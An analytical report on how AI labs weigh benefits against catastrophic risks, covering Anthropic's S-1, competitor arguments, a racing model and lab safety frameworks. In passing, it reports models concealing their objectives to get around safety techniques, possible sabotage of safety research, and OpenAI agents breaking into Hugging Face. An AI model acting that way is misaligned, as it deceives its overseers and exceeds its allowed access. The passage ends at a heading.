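Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing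 their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are. This account of misbehaving models is more candid than the one the White House received in 2025, although the models have also become far more capable since.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus covering them. Chakravorti has a point, even though the filing mentions human extinction, because risk factors are about what could reduce the value of the shares. They treat harm to the public as a possible cause of losses for shareholders. For example, Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which might lead to safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation and so hurt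 the business.

Even an honest list of the risks to investors would leave out much of the absolute risk, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid, while a catastrophe could cost other people far more than the whole company is worth. Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Most of the cost would then fall on people who own no shares.

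Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, accuses the company of downplaying the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing downplays how much Anthropic would be willing to pay for safety. The risk section is 69,800 words long, but most of it could be about more ordinary threats, such as losing key staff.

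Anthropic's founders are franker about incentives. They write that AI has unusually large effects on outsiders, both good and bad, and that encouraging the good effects and guarding against the bad ones conflicts somewhat with the "natural incentives of a for-profit company" (quoted in Turner, *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, 2026). The Straits Times reports that the company also acknowledged, in a draft of its IPO filing, that the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive (*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026).

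Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November lists third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of computing power, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue grows a great deal, which gives it a strong reason to judge that the next model's benefits exceed its risks.

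### One claim for five audiences

Anthropic has made claims about medicine to almost every audience, so these claims are a good test of whether it writes more precisely when more depends on the wording. Its charter promises only the long-term benefit of humanity and doesn't mention medicine.

The boldest version comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) quotes his prediction that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei specifies how much progress he expects, over what period, and compared with what human biologists would have achieved without AI, so people could at least argue after a decade about whether the prediction had come true. But it doesn't separate Anthropic's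 contribution from that of other labs, and progress in biology is hard to measure in years.

When Anthropic wrote to the White House five months later, it cited the essay but didn't use the prediction to support its requests. The medical benefits it listed were administrative, such as better healthcare delivery for veterans and fewer paperwork delays at the health department. Anthropic made a more ambitious claim to drug companies. MedCity News' *Anthropic Launches Claude Science to Court Pharma Ahead of IPO* quotes Zubair Jandali, who leads the company's commercial work in life sciences, telling them that Claude "can run the work" of research and not merely help with it. His claim is about Claude's abilities and doesn't address whether patients would get better drugs.

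Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that it believes AI will "profoundly accelerate" biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and the major infectious diseases, among others. The outcome is clearer than in the essay, because a cure is easier to recognise than a decade's worth of progress. But the sentence gives no date or rate, and because of the word "potentially", it would not be false even if the company cured none of these diseases. Anthropic is just as careful about what it has already achieved, reporting that Claude discovered a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps" for gene editing.

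Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, part of a planned annual series on the company's progress against its charter, gives specific examples of how Claude has been used. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to produce its situation report in under an hour, down from as much as a full day. In Burkina Faso, a team with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards. These showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and that only 1,762 of more than 6,000 women who came for prenatal care had given birth with a health worker present.

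These examples include who used the model and for what, and the Ebola example also includes a comparison. So far, the reported benefits are time saved and problems noticed, rather than lives saved. The work also took fairly ordinary skills, since a model can summarise reports and tabulate registers without being able to help someone design a pathogen. Another of the report's examples, in which Claude designed new proteins that bind to a chosen target, is closer to a dual-use capability. Anthropic describes this as early-stage work on new drugs that would normally take a specialist weeks or months per target, but doesn't report a treatment.

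Anthropic's wording became more precise, but only for small benefits. The S-1 dropped the essay's timetable for the large benefit, which would have to justify the most dangerous capabilities.

### Do the labs adjust their story to the audience?

Critics suspect that labs stress benefits when they want subsidies or lighter rules, and risks when they want to be taken seriously. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within two weeks OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

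OpenAI's record partly supports the suspicion. In 2025, when it wanted loans, tax credits and relief from state laws, it mentioned catastrophic risk only as one item in a list. By June 2026 it put safety first, though it still wanted pre-emption of state laws and predictable tax incentives. Its emphasis had changed more than its requests, but more capable models and new state laws may explain that shift at least as well as a change of audience.

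Anthropic fits the pattern less well. In a 2025 letter asking for more electricity and more federal use of AI, it also volunteered an unwelcome fact about its newest product. The S-1 is weak evidence either way, because the law would have required a long list of risks whether or not the company was sincere.

The companies answer that AI's benefits and dangers are both real. Anthropic's founders tell investors that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". A lab can reasonably tell each audience the part that concerns it, and the White House had asked about dominance. But the companies' answer is less convincing because none of these documents weighs the benefits against the dangers.

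Support for binding rules is better evidence, because rules can cost a company money. Some of this support cost little, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already law when OpenAI endorsed them in its agenda. Anthropic said in 2025 that the government should require tests if there was evidence of critical risks, which could have delayed its own products. But a rule that also binds competitors costs a company much less than acting alone. According to Mowshowitz, the S-1 shows that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but would adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did.

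Anthropic has lost federal business by limiting how the government may use its models. In 2025 it urged federal agencies to add AI wherever their staff process text, images, audio or video. In February 2026, as Nolan recounts, President Trump told all agencies to stop using its technology, because the company would not allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld that label in September. Anthropic gave up a customer it had courted, which is hard to explain if its warnings are only marketing. But the dispute was about what customers may do with a model, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would give up comparable revenue to avoid building a dangerous capability.

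## Does it matter that someone else would build it anyway?

When a lab builds a capability that it calls dangerous, part of its explanation is usually that refusing would change little, because a rival would build it instead. The full argument goes like this:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not any particular company builds it.
2. The outcome will be better if at least one developer at the frontier is careful.
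3. A developer can stay at the frontier only by building frontier capabilities, including dangerous ones.
4. So a careful developer should build them.

The conclusion follows only if the good a careful developer does at the frontier also outweighs the harm it adds by being there, and labs have offered little evidence that it does.

### How Anthropic's version developed

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described rapid AI progress as a predictable result of growing computing power. It argued that safety researchers had to work on the largest models because some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers would also need them to prove it. Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since research meant to make AI safer could also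 bring dangerous systems sooner.

At the time, Anthropic was trying to limit that effect. It generally didn't publish research on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The research argument therefore supports training a frontier model but not, by itself, selling one. The case for selling also depends on funding, because a company that sells nothing will struggle to pay for its next training run.

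*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

In 2023 Anthropic also planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards, and its Responsible Scaling Policy included such a promise until version 3 replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from a more ambitious list of protections for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to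 following" alone. Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all developers held back but none gains by holding back alone. It adds that the situation it fears, where one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, has not yet arisen.

Version 3 does include some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They cover models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a competitor finds a better protection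 that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover a close race against developers whose protections are weak or unknown, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If it goes ahead largely because its marginal risk is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the decision. Anthropic must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

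Defenders of the change argue that the old promise was a bad one. Protecting a model from the best-resourced state hackers could take years, so keeping the promise might have meant stopping for years while companies just behind Anthropic took advantage of the pause. If crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, a company's staff also have a reason to conclude that their model falls below it. And a leading company may be more persuasive when it proposes a joint pause than one that has stopped competing. These are stronger arguments against a fixed promise than against pausing. Critics reply that a promise isn't binding if a company can drop it when it becomes hard to keep.

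### OpenAI's competitor clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates an unprecedented route. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

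The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements for a kind of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with that capability at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

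The reasoning is that if a rival's unprotected model already gives attackers what they want, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop few of them. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of a careless developer, however weak those are. If five labs adopted it, a single careless rival could give all five a reason to loosen their safeguards, and each could report that its change added little risk. The requirement to acknowledge any change is valuable because it would at least let outsiders see this happening.

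Critics singled out this clause when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the framework more broadly for how much it leaves open.

### A rival one year behind

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability would save 400 people a year through better medicine and kill 1,000 people a year through misuse. If no rival ever built it, a lab that did would cause a net loss of 6,000 lives over ten years. If a rival would deliver the same capability a year later, with the same effects, the lab is responsible only for the extra year, a net loss of 600 lives. The lab's shares of the harm and the benefit both shrink by nine tenths, so building the capability is still a bad decision, though only a tenth as bad.

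A rival's existence therefore can't by itself turn a net harm into a net benefit. For that, the lab has to differ from the rival in some way, or the lab's arrival has to change what the rival does. The table adds some possible differences to the same example.

| Over ten years | Lives saved because the lab built it | Lives lost because the lab built it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival ever builds it | 4,000 | 10,000 | −6,000 |
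| An identical rival arrives after a year | 400 | 1,000 | −600 |
| The lab's safeguards also halve misuse until the rival arrives | 400 | 500 | −100 |
| As above, but the lab's release brings the rival forward by six months | 400 | 750 | −350 |
| The rival arrives after a year and copies safeguards that cut its own harm by a tenth | 400 | 500, then 900 fewer | +800 |

The lab's better safeguards help against attackers for only a year, because attackers can switch to the rival's model once it arrives. They would help against accidents for longer, since people who stayed with the safer model would still be protected. In this example, getting the rival to reduce its harm by a tenth does more good than halving the lab's own, because the reduction lasts for nine years.

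A lab that relies on this argument therefore needs good evidence about its influence on others. Anthropic says in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that staying at the frontier lets it put extra effort into especially beneficial uses, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy, and inform governments with more credibility than an outsider would have. The company tries to count only the effects it adds to those of the industry as a whole, which is the right approach.

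Anthropic's examples of its influence include Constitutional AI, a way of training models to follow written principles, and Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. Anthropic says others now use such methods widely. It was also the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and many others have since published safety frameworks. This is probably its best evidence of influence, but the company doesn't estimate how much harm any of this work prevented, or how much of it other labs or independent researchers would have done anyway. Its influence could also do harm, since labs that copied its promise to pause could also copy its decision to drop that promise.

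In *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected that the 2023 essay didn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work, or how the company's founders, funders and staff would resist their incentives to speed up. Anthropic's report partly answers the first objection, since competitors are more likely to adopt a practice that puts little burden on them. On the second, Anthropic writes that it wouldn't sacrifice everything to keep its place at the frontier, but doesn't specify what sacrifice would be too great.

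### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model how extra competitors affect safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

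Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*, which is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will accept defeat only if that is worth at least as much as winning, so the leader can win only if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. A leader can therefore be completely safe if its lead is at least *e*, but below that it has to reduce safety in proportion to its lead.

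Extra competitors make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the lead. With *n* teams, the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1). If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 1, going from two teams to five raises the average probability of disaster from 42% to 67%. If *μ* is 4, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners, the same change raises it from 12% to 27%. Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

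It also matters which team drops out. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader's advantage grows and it can put more effort into safety. If the leader withdraws, the next two teams are on average just as close together as the first two were, so the danger stays about the same. This partly supports Anthropic's view that a leader achieves little by stopping alone, and its promise to use a clear lead for safety. But it counts against a lab that is catching up with the leader, because even a well-intentioned lab adds to the danger by narrowing the gap.

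The model leaves out most of the ways labs say they help, so it can't settle the matter. In the model, every team has the same preferences, so none is more careful by nature. Teams also can't copy each other's safety methods, persuade a government to regulate or agree to slow down. The model is better evidence that joining a race does some harm than that the harm is always too great to justify joining.

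### Objections and replies

A common objection is that a leading lab speeds up the others, and Anthropic largely concedes it. In its February report, Anthropic lists several ways this could happen. Competitors can train models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic forbids and tries to prevent. They can also learn from leaks or work out Anthropic's methods by studying its models. Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry, and its demand for computing power encourages suppliers to produce more. So even if its own models are safe, Anthropic may be helping others build similar ones with weaker safeguards.

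Anthropic replies that faster progress might not be worse overall. It could preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It could also bring advanced AI while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. And advanced AI could arrive before computing hardware becomes plentiful enough to make progress even faster. But faster progress also leaves less time to improve safeguards, pass laws, and study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. Anthropic says it isn't obvious which effects are larger, and calls them "meaningful caveats" to its finding that risks are low.

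This uncertainty could change the result. In the worked example, speeding up the rival by six months raises the net loss from 100 lives to 350. A lab that doesn't know how much it speeds up its rivals can't be confident that its safeguards make up for the speedup.

Another objection is that believing the race is unavoidable helps to create it. Each lab hurries because it expects the others to, and so confirms their expectations. Labs can fairly reply that no single lab could end the race by changing its mind. But a lab that accepts this reply has a strong reason to support an agreement or law that would slow everyone down, since that would remove its excuse for racing.

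The hardest objection to answer is that every participant can use the same argument. If any one of five labs could leave and the other four would soon fill the gap, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they cause all of the harm. Defenders can reply that the argument applies only to developers who are more careful than the ones they would displace. Without an outside judge, that condition excludes almost nobody, because each lab is likely to think it meets it. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

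### The same argument about China

Governments make the same argument about rival countries. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of pausing, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI, Axios reported.

Even if Bessent is right that the United States should stay ahead, it doesn't follow that any particular American lab should keep going. With several American labs near the frontier, one could pause and the others would still hold the national lead. The argument is stronger against a pause by all of them at once, but even then it depends on the size of the lead, because a country that is a year ahead could spend some of that year on safety.

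China's progress also depends partly on American decisions. If the chip export controls that Anthropic supports do slow Chinese developers, the United States has an alternative to building powerful AI faster than China. Governments can also negotiate limits and inspect data centres, which companies can't easily do among themselves.

### What happened in 2026

Events in 2026 tested parts of the argument. In early summer, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Fortune (2026). A government can evidently hold back more than one leading lab. But these measures restricted access to finished models, not training, and covered only American companies.

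On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among those who signed. The signatories wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

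The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs feel trapped in a race and would like a way out. It required little of the labs, though, because the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down later. The next day Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

OpenAI's pause in training was a more direct test, because the company acted alone. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, gave two reasons for the pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its unreleased Astra model showed signs of reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results,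 on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it made the announcement. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

OpenAI released Astra a little over two weeks after the announcement, and its leaders were soon talking about the arrival of AGI. The company clearly stayed at the frontier despite the pause. This is evidence against the idea that a lab can never stop alone without falling behind, but the pause was too short and too partial to show what would happen if one lab stopped for a year. A lab that pauses could also lose more ground per week as its rivals automate their research. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were already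 using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In 2023 Anthropic had written that it should act as if safety might be unachievable until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. If safety did prove unachievable, it wrote, its role would be to raise the alarm and help prevent the development of dangerous AI. Hubinger's remarks are consistent with raising the alarm, but they also make it harder to justify continuing on the grounds that the company's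 research will solve the problem in time.

If the labs mean what they say about collective action, they should want rules that bind all of them. Their record on this is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic would adopt most of Amodei's pacing proposals only if its competitors did too. That is consistent with the collective-action argument, but it means those proposals will have no effect until a government or an industry agreement applies them to everyone.

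## How do the labs' safety frameworks weigh benefits against risks?

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Unlike a charter, it governs decisions about particular models, so a lab that weighs benefits against risks before acting should do so in its framework. Among the leading American labs, Anthropic has gone furthest. It requires itself to publish a risk-benefit determination, which records whether it judges that the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. Its first determination, in February 2026, was two sentences long. It made another in August, and both found that the benefits justified the risks.

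### The steps in Anthropic's policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to cover at least four threats:

- models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons
- models that help well-resourced teams develop novel ones
- misaligned models that sabotage an organisation which relies on them heavily
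- automated research that speeds up progress dangerously fast, above all in AI itself

For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do and which safeguards it has in place, then assesses the absolute risk that remains. After assessing overall risk, it makes a risk-benefit determination, explaining "whether, and if so why" it believes that corresponding benefits justify the risks.

The policy covers this step in one sentence, while its table of capability thresholds and safeguards takes up five pages. The policy doesn't specify how far benefits must exceed risks, which benefits count, or what Anthropic would do if the benefits fell short.

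Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. They also have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust then receive the decision and the internal criticism.

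Anthropic must add a benefits analysis if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that its own marginal contribution to that risk is small. The analysis covers "the benefits, if any" of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its conclusion.

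The board and the trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision. A partial role requires the extra analysis but not their approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls in interpreting the policy and is also one of the two people whose decision the board would review, so the officer can influence whether that review happens.

Saving the fuller analysis for high risks makes some sense, because a small risk needs little justification. But it means that Anthropic would have to examine the benefits closely for the first time when it had the most to lose by stopping. A company that measured the benefits while risks were low would have estimates from before so much depended on them.

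The timing of the risk-benefit determination also weakens it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, not with each model, and they cover models that people are already using. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't require a new risk-benefit determination. Anthropic can therefore release a model without a favourable determination, though an unfavourable one could still lead it to withdraw a model or change its plans.

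### What the February report counted

In February, Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated automated research as very low risk and novel weapons as low risk, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic published no probabilities for these ratings, although it says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage when choosing which threats to prioritise.

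About four of the report's roughly 100 pages cover the benefits that Anthropic sees in staying at the frontier: beneficial uses of its models, safety practices that others can copy, and information for governments and the public.

Most of the figures concern beneficial uses. Nonprofits get discounts of 70–75% on Anthropic's team and enterprise products. A dedicated team supports users with a strong social purpose in the same way that Anthropic supports its highest-paying customers. The company has also built software that connects Claude to scientific literature, and more than 10,000 scientists had used it in the previous 28 days.

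The other two groups list work Anthropic has done. Anthropic published its methods for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Its Clio system, which studies how people use AI while protecting their privacy, inspired similar work elsewhere. The company also advised governments on export controls, supported California's SB 53, and published experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it.

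Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep it able to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities". It cautioned that it might be speeding up other developers.

The table applies the seven requirements for a precise benefit claim to the two numerical examples and to the conclusion.

| The claim must state | Nonprofit discounts | Scientists' tools | The conclusion |
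|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cheaper access | Use of the tools | "Potentially beneficial activities" |
| Size | 70–75% off, with no number of recipients | More than 10,000 users | None |
| Who gains | Nonprofits | Scientists | Society |
| By when | Now | The previous 28 days | To date |
| Compared with what | The normal price | Nothing | Not being a frontier company |
| On what evidence | Anthropic's price list | Anthropic's usage data | The examples in the report |
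| Which capability | Claude in general | Searching and interpreting research | None in particular |

The two examples are fairly precise about what Anthropic supplied, but not about what anyone achieved with it. The figure of ten thousand scientists would be the same whether each had saved an hour or found a new drug target. It also doesn't show how many would otherwise have used a rival's model for the same task.

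Another problem with the conclusion is that it weighs benefits that come from the company against risks that come from its models. If Anthropic had withheld its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and kept selling the previous one, it could still have offered the discounts, advised governments and published most of its research, at least for a while. Those benefits therefore support releasing Opus 4.6 only to the extent that withholding it would have made Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. The report argues that losing that place would be damaging, but not that any particular release was needed to keep it.

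Anthropic's comparison is also narrower than the word "societal" suggests. It counts only the harms from four kinds of catastrophe, leaving out fraud, lost jobs and ordinary cyberattacks, which Anthropic handles through other policies and research. The listed benefits exclude most of what ordinary customers gain from Claude, which might well be worth more than everything on the list. A full comparison could turn out better or worse for Anthropic.

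Anthropic called its benefits section brief. It said the section might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose, and that Anthropic might then discuss the benefits in more detail.

### What changed in August

In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The assessment included Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than any Anthropic had on sale.

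The benefits section also grew. Mowshowitz summarises it in *Anthropic Risk Report* as a list of about a dozen items. Anthropic counted as benefits its cautious handling of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws and its opposition to federal pre-emption of them. It also counted its safeguards, its work on Claude's character and welfare, its openness about risks, its engagement with job losses and its programme of beneficial uses. Anthropic again concluded that continued development passed a cost-benefit test.

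Most of these items describe how Anthropic behaves. Good behaviour can be a benefit, but some of it is hard to weigh against the risks. Anthropic's safeguards lower the risk from its own models, and the risk ratings already include that reduction, so listing the safeguards as a benefit counts them twice unless other developers copied them. Refusing a military use helps the public only if the customer can't get the same thing from another company.

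Anthropic lists Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos Preview, among the benefits, but its report does not include cyberattacks among the core threats. Mowshowitz finds this odd, although he understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic therefore credits itself with releasing a dangerous capability carefully while barely counting the danger of that capability as a risk.

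The August report's discussion of biological weapons includes probabilities, which the benefits section lacks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that any one capable group would try to develop a weapon much worse than Covid at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 per group per decade, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. With ten such groups, the range would be 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000, which matches the range he reports. Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low.

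These figures show why a rating of "low" can't settle whether benefits exceed risks. Suppose that such a weapon would kill 20 million people, and that Anthropic's models made the catastrophe 10% more likely. The models would then cause 4,000 expected deaths a year at the top of the range and 10 at the bottom. If they also saved 1,000 lives a year, their benefits would far exceed their risks at the bottom of the range but fall short at the top. The death toll and the 10% increase are invented, but Anthropic would need figures of this kind to make a real determination, and would have to explain why it believed one end of the range more than the other.

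The ratings also depend on safeguards working as described. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on some conversations with outside contractors, because the company had marked the traffic as internal. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the filters. Anthropic considers it unlikely that anyone used these exchanges to make a weapon. But the February 2026 report's rating of the risk as very low relied on those filters, which had already been off for this traffic for nine months.

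Anthropic publishes some better evidence of benefits in its separate Public Benefit Report, where it reports that Claude helped defenders find over 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. As the Firefox case showed, the number of flaws found is weak evidence of how many were fixed, but it is closer to an outcome than a list of policies is. Anthropic could include such figures in its next determination and compare them with the attacks that the same capability makes possible, so that it weighs benefits against risks one capability at a time.

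### How other developers treat benefits

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent step. When a model reaches a High capability, an internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

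Benefits can still influence the decision, because the word "sufficiently" leaves room for judgement. A leader who expects a model to transform medicine may accept weaker safeguards than one who expects it to mostly write advertisements, but nobody has to write that reasoning down. Coggins and colleagues objected that OpenAI's framework lets its chief executive approve the release of very dangerous capabilities.

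The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body reviews the safety case before release. Under Google's general AI principles, benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks, but the framework has no step for applying that test to a model.

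Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) specifies more clearly when benefits count. Meta stops developing a model, whatever its benefits, if the model would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophic outcomes and the company can't reduce the risk. Meta calls this the Critical threshold. If a model would help substantially towards such an outcome but not enough to bring it about, Meta rates it High risk and keeps it internal while trying to lower the risk. Below the Critical threshold, Meta considers benefits as well as risks, and a leadership team decides. Meta doesn't publish a rule for how much benefit justifies a given level of risk.

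In China, Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in 2025 that sorts models into three zones by risk. Developers can release models in the green zone with routine monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. The framework calls for suspending development, deployment or both for models in the red zone.

| Framework | Do benefits enter the decision? | At what point | Who decides |
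|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, in a written determination | After the risk assessment, every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not as a formal step | Not applicable | Company leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not as a formal step | Not applicable | Internal governance bodies |
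| Meta, 2025 | Yes, without a stated ratio | Below the Critical threshold | A leadership team |
| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | The zones depend on risk | Not applicable | The developer using the framework |

A framework that leaves out benefits can be stricter or looser than one that weighs them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could refuse to release a hugely beneficial model because its safeguards were inadequate. They could also release a nearly useless model whose risks were just acceptable, since neither framework requires them to show that a model is worth any risk. Anthropic's policy would at least require the company to explain such a release eventually.

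### What outsiders have checked

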